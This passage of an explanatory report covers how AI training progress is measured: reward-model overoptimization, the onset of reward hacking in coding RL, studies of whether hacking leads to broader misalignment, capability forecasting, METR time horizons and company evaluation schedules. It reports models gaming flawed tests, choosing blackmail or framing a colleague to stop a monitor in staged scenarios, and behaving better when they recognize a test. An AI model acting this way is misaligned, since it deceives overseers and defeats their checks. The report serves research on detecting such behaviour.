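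KL worked better for comparing language models of different sizes. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best true score at almost the same KL. The larger model had a lower KL at any given step, so it would have peaked at a later step. This is limited evidence because it covers only two sizes. Runs with and without a KL penalty also had the same true score at the same KL, although the penalty made the score level off earlier.

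In a single run without a penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so its square root, d, was roughly proportional to steps. KL is mainly useful for comparing runs.

KL doesn't work for comparing different methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the weights. Even with 60,000 answers, KL is only about 10. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL, both to improve the true score and to damage it. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without affecting the reward model's score or the true score.

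*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The reward models of Gao and colleagues were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 preference comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how a limit on KL should depend on the number of comparisons.

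### Predicting scores from compute

For tasks with checkable answers, Khatri and colleagues found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve in compute C:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10%.

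The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, with a ceiling of 0.645 against a score that levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 if the fit began at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500. This was not an especially hard test, because the forecast covered only one doubling of compute and the curve was flattening. The fits also leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise in a different pattern. Across three repeated runs, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02.

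Different training methods can make different amounts of progress with the same compute. Raising the limit on answer length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score, and larger batches had a similar effect. In both cases, an early comparison would have favoured the setting with the lower final score. A larger mixture-of-experts model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute.

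One way to correct for such differences is to convert performance back into compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a 2023 measure called intrinsic performance, the minimum compute needed to train an equally good system. It resembles effective compute in pretraining.

In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how well S-shaped and logarithmic curves predicted later results. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test. After 200 steps on the same mathematics problems, the scores of a Qwen model and a Gemma model had moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

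Measured progress can also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. In many of one study's tests, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that a Qwen model had rarely solved before reinforcement learning, both success rates rose, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

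### When reward hacking begins

These curves predict the grader's score, which can keep rising after a model starts to exploit flaws in the grading. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code, basing the reward on an incomplete set of tests and checking the code with a complete set. The score on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. The score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share of answers that were hacks rose to about 65%. The true score rose and fell much as in the 2022 experiments, and anyone tracking only the reward would have missed the decline.

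*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the largest study of when hacking starts. It covers 325 runs on programming problems, using models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and two kinds of flawed grading. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks.

A model's hacking rate before training poorly predicted the onset of reward hacking during training. In one comparison, the model that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark. The onset also changed with the learning rate, the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the random seed.

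Sampling more answers per problem made hacking begin after fewer steps, probably because the model finds rare hacks in fewer steps. If 1 answer in 1,000 is a hack, a set of 16 answers contains at least one hack 1.6% of the time, and a set of 64 does 6.2% of the time. But the model may still write more answers before hacking begins. If quadrupling the answers per step halves the number of steps, the model writes twice as many answers in total. Batch size causes the same conflict between measures of progress in pretraining.

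Starting with easy problems also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when few correct answers compete with the hacks. Four problem orders that they designed and selected by simulation delayed the onset by 97% on average, compared with four simpler orders of the same problems. One of the simpler orders put the most hackable problems first, which makes the delay look larger. Even so, if reordering the problems can shift the onset this much, neither the number of steps nor the number of problems seen can determine when hacking starts.

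For each problem, the simulation tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, without running the language model. At every step it draws a set of answers from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities according to the rewards. A hack that earns reward on one problem can also make hacks more likely on others, and the simulation estimates the size of these effects from real runs.

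Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the median onset in eight training set-ups for the larger one, with an error of 11%. Using five real runs to predict the median of five others from the same set-up gave an error of 24%, so the onset varies a lot even between runs that differ only by chance. They counted runs that never reached the halfway mark as reaching it at the last step, which hides some of the uncertainty.

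*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which the grader was deliberately biased, for example towards answers that praise themselves. Hacking began at substantially different times, and in two settings it did not appear. The paper's explanation is that the model rarely produced the favoured behaviour by chance.

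### Signs before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues looked for an earlier signal by questioning the model about a fixed set of solutions. At each checkpoint, they asked whether a solution did the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and why the tests would accept a wrong one. Two other models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The scores for the three questions rose in that order, all before hacking became common. When a checkpoint had high scores but little hacking, hacking became frequent later in training.

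When the team switched the reward to the complete tests, hacking largely stopped but the scores stayed high. Hacking quickly resumed when they brought back the incomplete tests. A low hacking rate can therefore mean either that the model hasn't learned to hack or that hacking doesn't currently increase its reward.

Measures computed from the weights may also help. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compared the main direction of the weight updates at checkpoints 20 and 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run, where 1 means identical, and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with hacking. Comparing two checkpoints so far apart can't show when the hacking began.

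### Whether broader misalignment follows

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its training tasks became misaligned more broadly, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. Other teams have since tried to reproduce this with open models, with conflicting results.

The clearest support comes from Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B for 24 steps on programming problems with incorrect tests, using a prompt that described possible hacks. They measured misalignment with an automated audit and two staged scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as hacking began, but not in runs that never hacked. The published curves average several runs, so they can't show whether misalignment rose before, at or after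 the step when each run started to hack.

Models told in the prompt that hacking was acceptable in this case still hacked, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked. Training models beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents with a similar message raised misalignment instead. Those models said they approved of hacking, yet their misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for ordinary hacking models. By the end, nearly all answers in both groups were hacks, so the hacking rate alone could not have predicted the difference.

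In the UK AI Security Institute report *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment in four open models. The table shows the percentages of misaligned responses in the four runs in which models learned about the hacks only from synthetic documents and then began to use them.

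| Model | Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1 | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 2 | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1 | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2 | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

In the first run, the colleague scenario accounts for 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Two runs of the same model differ by 26 points on that scenario. For most runs, the team measured misalignment only at a checkpoint just after hacking peaked, so the results are little evidence about timing. Jose and Stastny also note that the UK team found no measurable benefit from telling models that hacking was acceptable.

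*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Yudelson and Ivanov, provides the strongest evidence against a general link between reward hacking and broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of flawed programming tasks without telling the models about the hacks. Both models learned to hack often, and to some extent they also hacked in unfamiliar tasks. Training made essentially no difference to their results on tests of broader misalignment. A prompt that called hacking evil and forbade it reduced the hacking only for a while, but even then the models did not become more broadly misaligned.

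Both models did become misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them directly on examples of narrow bad behaviour. They suggest that the models learned a collection of tricks instead of a general disposition, or that earlier teams' synthetic documents had tied hacking to a malicious character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short or poorly tuned.

Later checkpoints may be harder to judge, because models increasingly recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes work that tracked how often OLMo-3 mentioned being in a test. The rate was almost zero during pretraining, rose sharply after fine-tuning on example answers, fell after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rose again after reinforcement learning. Extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled the rate. In separate experiments, reasoning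 about being in a test reduced covert misbehaviour, so a low misalignment score late in training may partly reflect the model's recognition of the test. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had no warning of misalignment of that severity from its audits before release.

### The start of hacking as a clock

In the Llama experiment, all the runs had the same length, and misalignment rose in the ones that hacked. Within that set-up, whether a run had begun to hack was therefore a better indicator of misalignment than how many steps it had taken, at least when the prompt didn't approve of hacking.

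The rate of reward hacking is a poor measure of progress for comparing set-ups, since models that hack at similar rates range from clearly misaligned to apparently unchanged. The order of events can also differ. In the UK experiments, training on synthetic documents alone raised misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. One Olmo 32B run learned to hack and then stopped.

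The start of hacking is therefore most useful as a signal to begin testing for other bad behaviour. To detect it, a developer needs a second grader without the first one's flaws, such as the complete tests that Beigi and colleagues used. Testing at fixed step counts is riskier. Nearly every Llama run that began with synthetic documents was hacking after 10 to 15 steps, so a first test at step 20 would have missed the change.

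## Forecasting when a capability arrives

Testing a checkpoint reveals an ability only after the model has gained it. Developers and governments often want to know earlier, so they need a forecast. It can be expressed in tokens, compute, loss or calendar time. Each measure works only if something else stays constant, and when it doesn't, the forecasts can differ by months or years.

### One loss threshold, several model sizes

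Suppose a skill appears when the loss falls to 2.0. The original Chinchilla formula gives the training that each of three models would need:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 35 trillion | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| 5 billion | 6.7 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| 20 billion | 0.94 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |

If a developer sees the skill appear in the 5-billion-parameter model and expects it at the same point in the 20-billion-parameter one, the forecast is off by a factor of seven when that point is measured in tokens, but only 1.8 when it is measured in compute. To convert compute into time, we need to know how fast training budgets grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that rate, budgets grow 1.8-fold in about five months. If growth slowed to twofold a year,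 the same increase would take about ten months.

The two compute figures are similar because both models are fairly close to the most efficient size for reaching this loss, about 15 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model needs more than five times as much compute as the largest one.

Uncertainty about the formula matters more than the choice between the two larger models. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, the 20-billion-parameter model needs 3.0 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which makes the forecast ten months later. The 5-billion-parameter model never gains the skill, because its loss can't fall below 2.02. A small error in the threshold is just as serious, because by the original formula, reaching a loss of 2.0 takes about six times as much compute as reaching 2.1, or 15 months of growth.

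### Estimating effective compute

Better training methods also bring a capability forward, so forecasters estimate effective compute from past models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published results on standard test texts. They started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

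effective parameters = parameters × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = tokens × e^(b × years)

The fit shows how large a and b must be to explain why newer models had lower losses than older ones of the same size trained on the same amount of text. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so their growth rates add. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 14 months and effective tokens every 21, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

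Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over three years, that progress would multiply effective compute by 20 at the central estimate, and by 6 to 256 across the interval. Combined with 4.1-fold annual growth in physical compute, the central estimate implies that effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. At that rate, the 1.8-fold gap between the two models equals about three months of growth, rather than the five months implied by physical compute alone.

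The estimate assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues also tried versions of the formula whose exponents differed or changed over time. These fitted the data about as well, so we can't tell from the historical record whether the assumption is true.

Gundlach and colleagues tested it by training small models with old and new methods and comparing the compute each needed to reach the same loss. Changes such as better optimizers and activation functions mostly saved less than half the compute each, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the changes together achieved 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, the total at small scale was under 100-fold, compared with the about 22,000-fold that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023.

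Most of the difference seems to come from scale. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a running summary. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at 4.4. When extrapolated to the compute of a 2023 model, the gain from switching to transformers is 352-fold and the gain from all the changes together is 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is very long, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot.

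The growth rate also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. These models need about half the compute of a dense transformer at any scale, so their gain over dense transformers stays at twofold, a growth rate of zero. Their gain over LSTMs grows 63% a year even though the method doesn't change, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute grows. A forecaster who extends a trend measured against old methods may therefore be predicting gains that current developers have already had.

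*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows what this could mean for the future. The usual model is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The paper contrasts it with an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100 in both models. Raising A to 1,000 increases capability to 10,000 in the usual model but leaves it at 100 in the alternative, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. The paper also offers a less restrictive reading of the evidence, in which researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were looking for such methods while compute was growing, and might find other methods if it stopped growing.

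### Early checkpoints or finished small models

A developer can forecast what a large model will do by training a small model to the end or by starting the large run and testing an early checkpoint. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) compared how well the two methods predict which passages of its training text the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would memorize. They gave each model 32 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

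The finished 12-billion-parameter model memorized some passages, and the table shows what share of them each forecaster had also memorized. Compute is relative to the finished model's full training run.

| Finished smaller model | Compute | Share found | Compute of the 12-billion checkpoint | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 55% | 16% | 50% |
| 2.8 billion | 23% | 66% | 30% | 58% |
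| 6.9 billion | 58% | 80% | 58% | 71% |

The finished small model did better in every row, with no more compute. Below about 1% of the full run's compute, however, larger, less-trained models gave better forecasts. The comparison is approximate because the team compared checkpoints on only the first 23 million passages. The learning rate was also still falling at the checkpoints, which may have hidden some of what the model had stored.

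Neither method is reliable enough to rule out that a private document will be memorized. Even with 58% of the compute, the better one missed a fifth of the memorized passages. But when the methods predicted that a passage would be memorized, they were right about 90% of the time or more.

These forecasts assume that the large model will memorize the same things as the small one, plus some more. That is mostly true here, but a developer would want to know what else the large model will memorize. Forecasting a new ability is similarly difficult, because a small model that lacks it gives little indication of when a larger one will have it.

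### Fine-tuning to bring the onset forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some information out of models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the ability appear at a higher loss, and more examples shift it further. The team measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated back to almost none:

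score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

Here E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, B is the score before that, and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants come from fitting both equations to all the fine-tuned checkpoints at once. In the forecast of when an ordinary model will gain the ability from a prompt alone, D is the small number of examples in the prompt.

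They fitted the equations to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted onset was within 0.1 nats of the real one. The next table shows the ratio of the compute used by the first model with the ability to the compute used by the most advanced model needed for a successful forecast. The last column converts this ratio into time, assuming compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

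| Test | Compute ahead | Time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 12 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 5 months |

A year's warning would be useful, but a 0.1-nat margin of error is generous, because lowering the loss by that much can take a lot of compute. Most of the errors were much smaller than that. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed between two that succeeded, which the team attributes to noise.

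The method assumes that small and large models with the same loss have the same ability, before and after fine-tuning. This held in the first OpenLLaMA series, where models of all three sizes gained about equally from fine-tuning when they had the same loss. A second OpenLLaMA series, trained on different text, gained the MMLU ability at a higher loss, measured on the same test text for both series. The equations predicted this too, but only after the team refitted them to small models from the second series.

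Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody has been able to check. Meta's Llama 2 models solve almost none of the programming problems in a test called APPS. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, solves 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear after loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. To test this, Meta would have had to train a larger Llama 2 on the same data.

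### Ceilings for post-trained models

A forecast for a base model may miss the capabilities that companies can add with further training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a ceiling, the score that 98% of post-trained models fall below at a given amount of pretraining compute. It uses data from thousands of open models to fit an S-shaped curve relating the ceiling to compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 42% on GPQA.

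To test whether the ceilings last, the team fitted them to models from one period and checked them on models from the following three months. In a typical range of compute, the share of new models below the ceiling differed from 98% by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. A ceiling of 100% everywhere would have been off by only 2 points, so a second measure, which also penalizes ceilings for being too high, is better evidence. The compute-based ceiling had 21% less error than the flat one on that measure.

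The ceilings are based on the assumption that post-training methods will stay about as effective as they are. This was roughly true from one period to the next for four of the six tests, but badly wrong for competition mathematics. In a related fit, the competition mathematics ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data. The ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 15% to 52%. The team tested the ceilings only within the range of compute already seen, so the results don't show how well the ceilings would predict the scores of a model larger than any before it.

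### From loss to human-level text

A more ambitious approach forecasts from the loss instead of individual tests. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, proposed the Direct Approach. It estimates how much text an ideal judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They argue that if the judge would have to read more than the length of a scientific paper, the model could probably do the work of writing one.

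The calculation uses the gap between the model's loss and the floor, the loss of a perfect predictor. When the judge reads human text, each token adds that many nats of evidence, on average, that the model didn't write it. The judge therefore needs about

tokens = ln(odds required) / (loss − floor)

Reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes 4.6 nats of evidence. That is 46 tokens if the gap is 0.1 nats per token, and 46,000 tokens if it is 0.0001. Real judges need more text than ideal ones, so the approach includes a factor for how much more.

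It assumes that a scaling law fitted to existing models will hold far beyond them. It also requires a precise value for the floor, which we don't have. For a model with a loss of 1.85, the original Chinchilla floor of 1.69 gives 29 tokens, while the refitted floor of 1.82 gives about 140. The compute estimate is even more sensitive. A tenfold increase in the length of text takes about 3 million times as much compute under the original constants and 400,000 times as much under the refitted ones.

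A model can also be useful for research without writing like a person, and reinforcement learning can teach it things that imitation wouldn't, so Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound on the compute required. But changing the second decimal place of the floor changes this bound by orders of magnitude, so it gives very little help with dates.

### Trends over calendar time

The best-known forecasts now use calendar time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that horizons double about every 3.6 months. By then, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours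 on METR's new tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) showed that the doubling time depends on where the trend starts. The table shows when models that start at 27 hours would reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, under different estimates of the doubling time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 196 days | 17 months |
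| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 11 months |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8 months |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 9 months |

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated doubling time. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. People had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set, and METR estimated the other times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would move a forecast by about four months at the November rate.

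The time a task takes humans may not be an even scale of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7, so models passed through this range between those two. Some of the fast growth in horizons since 2023 may therefore be due to the uneven scale. The scale can't explain fast growth at horizons of many hours, because Fithian's conversion from human time to difficulty is close to a straight line there.

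Forecasts from the trend have recently been too low. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about 5 hours for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra called her forecast much too conservative, but noted that the interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November estimate of 27 hours looks close to her forecast, but it was measured on harder tasks.

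Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The extrapolated figures come from a different index of capability, so this isn't a direct test of METR's measurements, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures that concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers, and warns that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

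A calendar trend assumes that whatever drives progress keeps growing at the same rate. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and horizons double every 3.6 months, compute grows about 1.5-fold per doubling. If horizons depended only on compute, and compute growth slowed to twofold a year, horizons would take more than seven months to double.

### When AI speeds up the research

The calendar trend has become a less reliable guide because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution probably explained most of the speedup. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range for the speedup as roughly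 1.3 to 3 times.

If better models speed up research, the doubling time should get shorter. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of work, then takes 17 months instead of 22. Going from 27 hours to 167 hours takes only about a month less, so several more doublings may pass before we can clearly tell from the data whether the trend is steady or accelerating.

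Limited compute could slow the acceleration. If better algorithms only help at larger scales, as in the extreme model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, research would soon have to wait for more chips. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organizations were also very unsure how to interpret what they saw.

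## When company policies and laws call for an evaluation

Forecasts can be wrong by months, so AI companies also commit to testing their models for dangerous abilities at set points. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set those points mainly by effective compute. They have since switched to other criteria, such as calendar time, the release of a new model or the start of a new training stage. Compute still determines which models the laws cover, but not when developers must test them.

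### Testing after a fixed multiple of compute

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test for dangerous abilities every time effective compute grew fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

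OpenAI chose the shortest interval. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the company's first framework from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test a model at least every time effective compute doubled. It would first fine-tune the model for the dangerous ability being tested, so that the results would be closer to what a determined user could get the model to do.

Testing at intervals is safe only if the tests trigger a warning well before the model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore had a safety buffer of six times the effective compute, larger than the fourfold interval between tests. Suppose a training run uses compute at a constant rate, and on day 10 the model falls just short of triggering the warning. The next test comes at four times the compute, on day 40. The model could become dangerous at six times the compute, on day 60, so Anthropic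 would have 20 days to finish testing and act. For comparison, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a target of about a month to finish the tests and reach a decision.

In the 2025 version, Anthropic also planned to use a weighted mix of datasets, such as code and science, to track effective compute during pretraining, and called the method an open research question. It had no such measure for fine-tuning and prompting, so it tracked those in calendar time.

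By then Anthropic had lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It explained in October 2024 that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods.

### How much of a run falls between tests

If a model is tested each time its training compute grows by a fixed multiple, and training runs at constant speed, each interval between tests lasts longer than the one before. For example, if tests come at every fourfold increase and the last falls exactly at the end of the run, the previous test took place a quarter of the way through. The table also gives the fall in loss after that earlier test for a run of 10 trillion tokens, using the original Chinchilla formula.

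| Interval | Previous test | Share of run after it | Fall in loss after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 50% of the run | 50% | 0.020 nats |
| 4× | 25% | 75% | 0.045 nats |
| 6× | 17% | 83% | 0.061 nats |

A fourfold increase in tokens lowers the loss by less as training continues. By the formula, the loss falls by 0.25 nats when the increase starts from 5 billion tokens, 0.13 from 50 billion and 0.04 from 5 trillion. A company that tested its model each time the loss fell by a fixed amount would therefore test often early in training, when the model can do little, and rarely near the end.

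Small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. If tests in the ZGCM-1 run had been spaced fourfold apart, with the last at the end of the main stage, the one before it would have come at about 1.05 trillion tokens. After that point, the model's score more than doubled on GSM-Symbolic and rose by about half on HumanEval. If those had been dangerous skills, the developer would not have learned about most of the improvement until three trillion tokens later.

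*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues against Anthropic's interval on the grounds that something dangerous could emerge within a threefold increase in compute or less. It cites Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads as evidence that a model's use of context can emerge fully within a fivefold increase. The evidence is stronger for a single large model, because the heads formed within about one doubling of tokens, so even OpenAI's interval could have contained the whole change. But nobody has shown that a dangerous skill would appear as abruptly.

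Companies also test the finished model, so the interval between tests during training mainly determines how late they find out what the model can do. The delay matters because someone could steal the weights in the meantime, and the model may already be running code in training. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to pause pretraining if a new model became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. To pause on time, Anthropic would have had to track capability between the full tests.

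### What replaced the intervals

Anthropic dropped the fourfold rule from its timetable in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy now sets a fixed schedule for publication instead of testing, with a Risk Report due every three to six months. The report covers the abilities of Anthropic's models, the safeguards on them and the remaining risk, and it explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk.

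Two events call for an extra analysis between reports. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 from July, these are:

- Anthropic publicly releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- Anthropic determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

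The 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, not when the model gains the ability. A company that investigates slowly can therefore delay the start, though the regular report limits the delay. Version 3.4 also sets a cut-off date for the models in each report, no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic (2026) explained the overhaul mainly by problems with capability thresholds. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it. Its models did well on most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, yet the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that it couldn't meet the strictest safeguards alone and that governments had been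 slow to act. It gave no reason for dropping the fourfold trigger in particular.

These are good reasons to doubt that a test result should determine what a company does next, but weaker reasons to stop scheduling tests by effective compute, because changing the date of an ambiguous test doesn't make it clearer.

When progress speeds up, a calendar schedule also allows more growth in effective compute between evaluations. Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, threefold from more computing power and threefold from better algorithms. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

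| Time between reports | Growth at 9× a year | Growth at 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7× | 3× |
| 6 months | 3× | 9× |

At the normal rate, a six-month gap between tests allows less than the fourfold increase that the old rule used. At the doubled rate, which is roughly what METR found at Anthropic in November 2026, it allows more than an eightfold increase. A fourfold rule would have shortened the time between tests from about 7.6 months to 3.8 months without any change to the policy.

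Anthropic still uses the rate of progress as a threshold for stricter measures. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By version 3.4, Anthropic would consider the threshold met if models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observed or expected a doubled rate of progress that plausibly came from automation. Once the threshold is met, an outside review is required if the public version of a Risk Report omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

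Google DeepMind now schedules evaluations by development stage instead of by sixfold increases in effective compute. Under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), the company carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. After each post-training run, it checks whether later versions have gained important abilities, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

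This suits models that improve mostly through post-training, where a small amount of compute can change a lot. But the only firm deadline for a full assessment is external release. Google also assesses checkpoints during development, but "as appropriate", so an outsider can't tell whether a model in internal use has had a test it should have had. Google keeps a buffer by setting its alert thresholds to give warning if a model might reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

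### OpenAI's conditions for continuing a run

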